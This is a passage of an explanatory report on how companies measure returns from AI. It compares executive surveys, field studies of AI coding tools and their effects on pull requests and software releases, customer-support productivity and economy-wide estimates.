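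Respondents were much more positive about their own work, and 80% of those who use AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive. Part of the difference may be real, since companies often fail to turn saved time into lower costs or more sales. But people are also poor judges of their own speed. In *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, Dubach describes a trial by the research group METR in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to what AI does now, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

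Surveys by companies that sell AI show a similar spread. *Execs see AI value, but ROI is still elusive* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a Google Cloud survey in which more than eight in ten executives saw value from AI, but only a quarter saw a return on investment. Almost all the executives said that AI agents make both cost savings and revenue growth possible. The table compares the main results.

| What counted as a gain | Survey (all 2026) | Share of respondents |
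|---|---|---|
| Value from AI | Google Cloud | Over 80% |
| Being more productive at work | McKinsey | 80% |
| Any positive effect on the organisation's earnings | McKinsey | 37% |
| Moderate or high confidence in showing the finance chief an outcome | Tokenomics Foundation | 26% |
| A return on investment | Google Cloud | About 25% |
| At least 5% of earnings and "significant" value | McKinsey | 6% |

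Depending on the survey chosen, this table could support a claim that AI is working for four companies in five or for one in seventeen. The surveys reached different people, but most of the spread comes from differences in their questions. Even the stricter results rely on respondents' own estimates, and few respondents are likely to have run a controlled comparison.

The answers also depend on how long a company is prepared to wait. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* found in August 2026 that large firms were increasing their AI spending despite a payback period of five to six years. If a project costs $6 million and gains $1 million a year, it is still $4 million short after two years. Its owner would truthfully tell a survey that there was no return yet, though the project might be exactly on plan. Patience could also explain an earlier finding by the advisory firm Teneo. Mousicos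 (2025), in *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns*, reports that chief executives planned to go on investing although their results so far had been patchy. (So could a fear of falling behind.)

McKinsey's respondents seem more troubled by cost than the foundation's. One in five said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs, including tokens. High performers, the companies that gain the most from AI, were about three times as likely as others to have limited their use of coding agents for this reason (18% against 6%).

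Several surveys also try to identify what successful companies do differently. *'The progress is real'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the consultancy Deloitte found some firms are finally seeing returns but lack insight into what works. McKinsey, which sells advice on reorganising, found that nearly three quarters of the respondents it classed as high performers had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. However, there were only 92 high performers, and a company that is already doing well can more easily afford to reorganise.

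JBizNews' *Why CFOs—not chief AI officers—are the secret* reports on a survey of 1,006 executives by the Return on AI Institute. Where the finance chief was responsible for getting value from AI, 76% of respondents reported a great deal of it, a much higher share than for any other role. But this group was only 2% of respondents, or about 20 people, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about half to nine tenths. A company may also put its finance chief in charge of AI only once the gains are large enough to count.

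### A company that doubled its code changes

Programming is the best place to look for measured results because software companies record nearly everything their programmers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one such company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before the company adopts it.

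In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on seats or tokens. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Some of that increase may not have come from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. If a new user's output rises 50% while the comparison group's rises 10%, the effect of AI is 1.5 divided by 1.1, or about 1.36, a 36% increase. By this method, developers using AI as heavily as they did in April 2026 produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without it.

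The estimate of 1.46 could be too low, because it excludes any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as automated code review. It could also be too high, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14% and 18%, and chance could explain either result. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They are confident that AI raised output, but not about by how much.

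The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. High output may partly explain heavy use, since a developer with more to do has more reason to use AI. The effect was 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones it was 12%, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Spending on tokens rose much faster than output. The company spent $42 per developer on Claude Code in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026. That is about $1.60 per pull request in July and $19 in April. Some of this rise came from switching tools, because the July figure leaves out Cursor, a rival tool that the company later dropped.

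Even so, the tokens cost much less per pull request than the developers did. If AI was responsible for 14 of a developer's 44 monthly pull requests, as the main estimate implies, each of those 14 cost about $61 in tokens. A developer who earns $200,000 a year and would otherwise open 30 pull requests a month is paid about $550 for each one. The company made an excellent investment if the extra pull requests were worth as much as the other 30, but He and colleagues didn't measure their value.

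The researchers checked whether developers were gaming the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The extra work went to the people who review code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers made up much of the difference.

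Quality did not drop suddenly. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they didn't follow AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. But these checks would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in three years. The technology chief's metric, merged pull requests, captured the gain in output but not this shift in who was checking it.

### From code to finished software

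Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed developers' work further, from lines of code to software that people could download. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's internal data to identify who was using some of the AI tools. They matched each new user with a similar developer from a year earlier, because by 2025 many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

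The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for people to use. The last column gives the value of the extra work at a company that pays its developers $20 million a year, assuming each additional unit is worth what an average one cost before.

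| What the company counts | Output compared with no AI | Apparent value of the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | $326 million |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | $58 million |
| Commits | 2.8 times | $36 million |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | $30 million |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | $10 million |
| Releases | 1.3 times | $6 million |

A company that counted commits would estimate a gain six times as large as one that counted releases, even if both had the same developers and software. Nobody would believe the figure based on lines of code, but $36 million might go unchallenged in a presentation if the company never checked how many products it had shipped.

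The widely quoted 180% increase in coding activity is for commits. It is the sum of separate estimates for autocomplete (36%), interactive agents (109%) and autonomous agents (34%). The 30% increase in releases includes only autocomplete and interactive agents, because autonomous agents can't release software themselves.

Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub's paid plan had no lasting effect on commits, and adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting rise of about 23%. Both results are well below the 109% rise for interactive agents, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of that gain.

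The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But when Demirer and colleagues added up how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months, they found no increase in any of the app stores they studied. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them.

These results leave out software that companies write for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because coding agents let it build its own. An internal tool that replaces a $100,000 subscription is a return that no app store would record. The app figures are therefore better evidence about returns for people who sell apps than for a bank that automates its own paperwork.

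The two studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. In the study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose as they gained experience with AI, and users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after new models came out. Demirer and colleagues followed early adopters of Claude Code and saw the gain jump when Anthropic released a better model, which they take as evidence that the models matter more than practice. He and colleagues had only 36 non-users left after the last release, so their test of whether new models increase the gains is weak. A company should spend more on training if practice drives the gains, and can wait for the next model if it doesn't.

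### Why gains shrink before they reach the customer

The simplest explanation is that AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose a new feature takes ten days, three to write the code and seven to agree on the design, review the code, test it and release it. If AI makes coding three times as fast, the feature takes eight days and the team can finish 25% more features. If AI wrote the code instantly, the feature would still take seven days, and the team could finish only 43% more.

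Demirer and colleagues describe the same problem with an economic model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At zero, extra code would be useless without extra reviewers, and at very high values code could replace reviewers almost entirely.) If both inputs equal 1 before AI, a standard formula with their estimates is:

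output of a stage = (0.75 × previous stage's output<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25 × human effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

If the amount of code triples and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by about 53%. When the calculation is repeated through all five later stages, releases rise by only 9%. Unlimited code would also raise releases by about 9%, because by then human effort is the only limit.

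Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. They fitted it to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than the model predicts, probably because they also help at later stages. So the gap between code and releases could narrow as AI does more of the reviewing and testing.

Companies can also reorganise around the slow stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises making teams smaller and moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. The company that He and colleagues studied did something similar when it used software for much of its reviewing, though it accepted less human scrutiny as a result.

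Metrics taken early in the chain therefore usually overstate the return on AI, and they overstate it more the further they are from the customer. Token counts come first, since they measure what goes into the work. Pull requests, which some of the most confident respondents in the foundation's survey track, come in the middle. The foundation proposes starting with the share of tasks that AI completes, but even that is measured before the customer decides whether to stay.

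Early metrics are still useful because later ones can take a long time to change. The company in He and colleagues' paper made little progress towards its target at first and came close only in the tenth month. A finance chief who had looked at releases or revenue in the third month might have cancelled a programme that was working. Economists saw a longer delay with computers. Companies bought them in large numbers from the 1970s to the 1990s but saw the returns only after reorganising work and training people to use them. A sensible company would use early metrics to decide whether to continue an experiment and wait for later ones before claiming a return.

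### Field studies outside programming

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises a study of customer support, the closest match to the invented support desk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI assistance raised support workers' productivity by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% for novices. If AI helped the desk's staff handle 15% more tickets an hour, the staff cost of a ticket would fall from $6 to about $5.22. The company would save about $47,000 of staff time a month on the 60,000 tickets that its AI agent doesn't complete.

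Novices gained most in that study, so an experienced support team should expect less than the average gain. The study also covers an early tool that suggested replies to staff, while today's AI agents can handle whole tickets. It is good evidence that AI can help in this kind of work, but a company would need to test the 15% figure before using it in its own business case.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with some tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. A firm that measured only the tasks where AI helped would overestimate how much AI helps with its other work.

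Measured gains across whole workforces have been much smaller. Fisher (2025), in *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*, reports on a National Bureau of Economic Research study that found average time savings of 2.8%, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. The researchers found no change yet in earnings or working hours.

For an employee who costs $80,000 a year, saving 13 minutes, or 2.8% of working time, is worth about $187 a month if the company can use all of it. A $20 seat would easily pay for itself, but an employee who used $200 of tokens a month would need to save more time than the average. Agents have become far more capable since the study, so workers may well save more time now, but agents also use more tokens.

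Employees may not feel that AI saves them time. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 workers. AI made them more productive but didn't reduce their work, and the researchers warned that employers might come to expect the higher output all the time, which could lead to burnout. The company got more work for the same pay, which is a return as long as employees don't leave.

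### The US economy as a whole

Demirer and colleagues say it is still an open question how much gains like these will raise the output of a whole economy, and they compare it with an older worry about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Some economists argue that bottlenecks could hold back a national economy in the same way as a software team. Even if AI fully automated some tasks, the tasks people still had to do would limit how much total output could rise.

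Moderate productivity gains from AI would be hard to see in national statistics, so weak statistics wouldn't prove that companies are wasting their money on it. If half of American workers saved 2.8% of their time and turned all of it into extra output, the economy would produce about 1.4% more. Spread over three years, that would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI.
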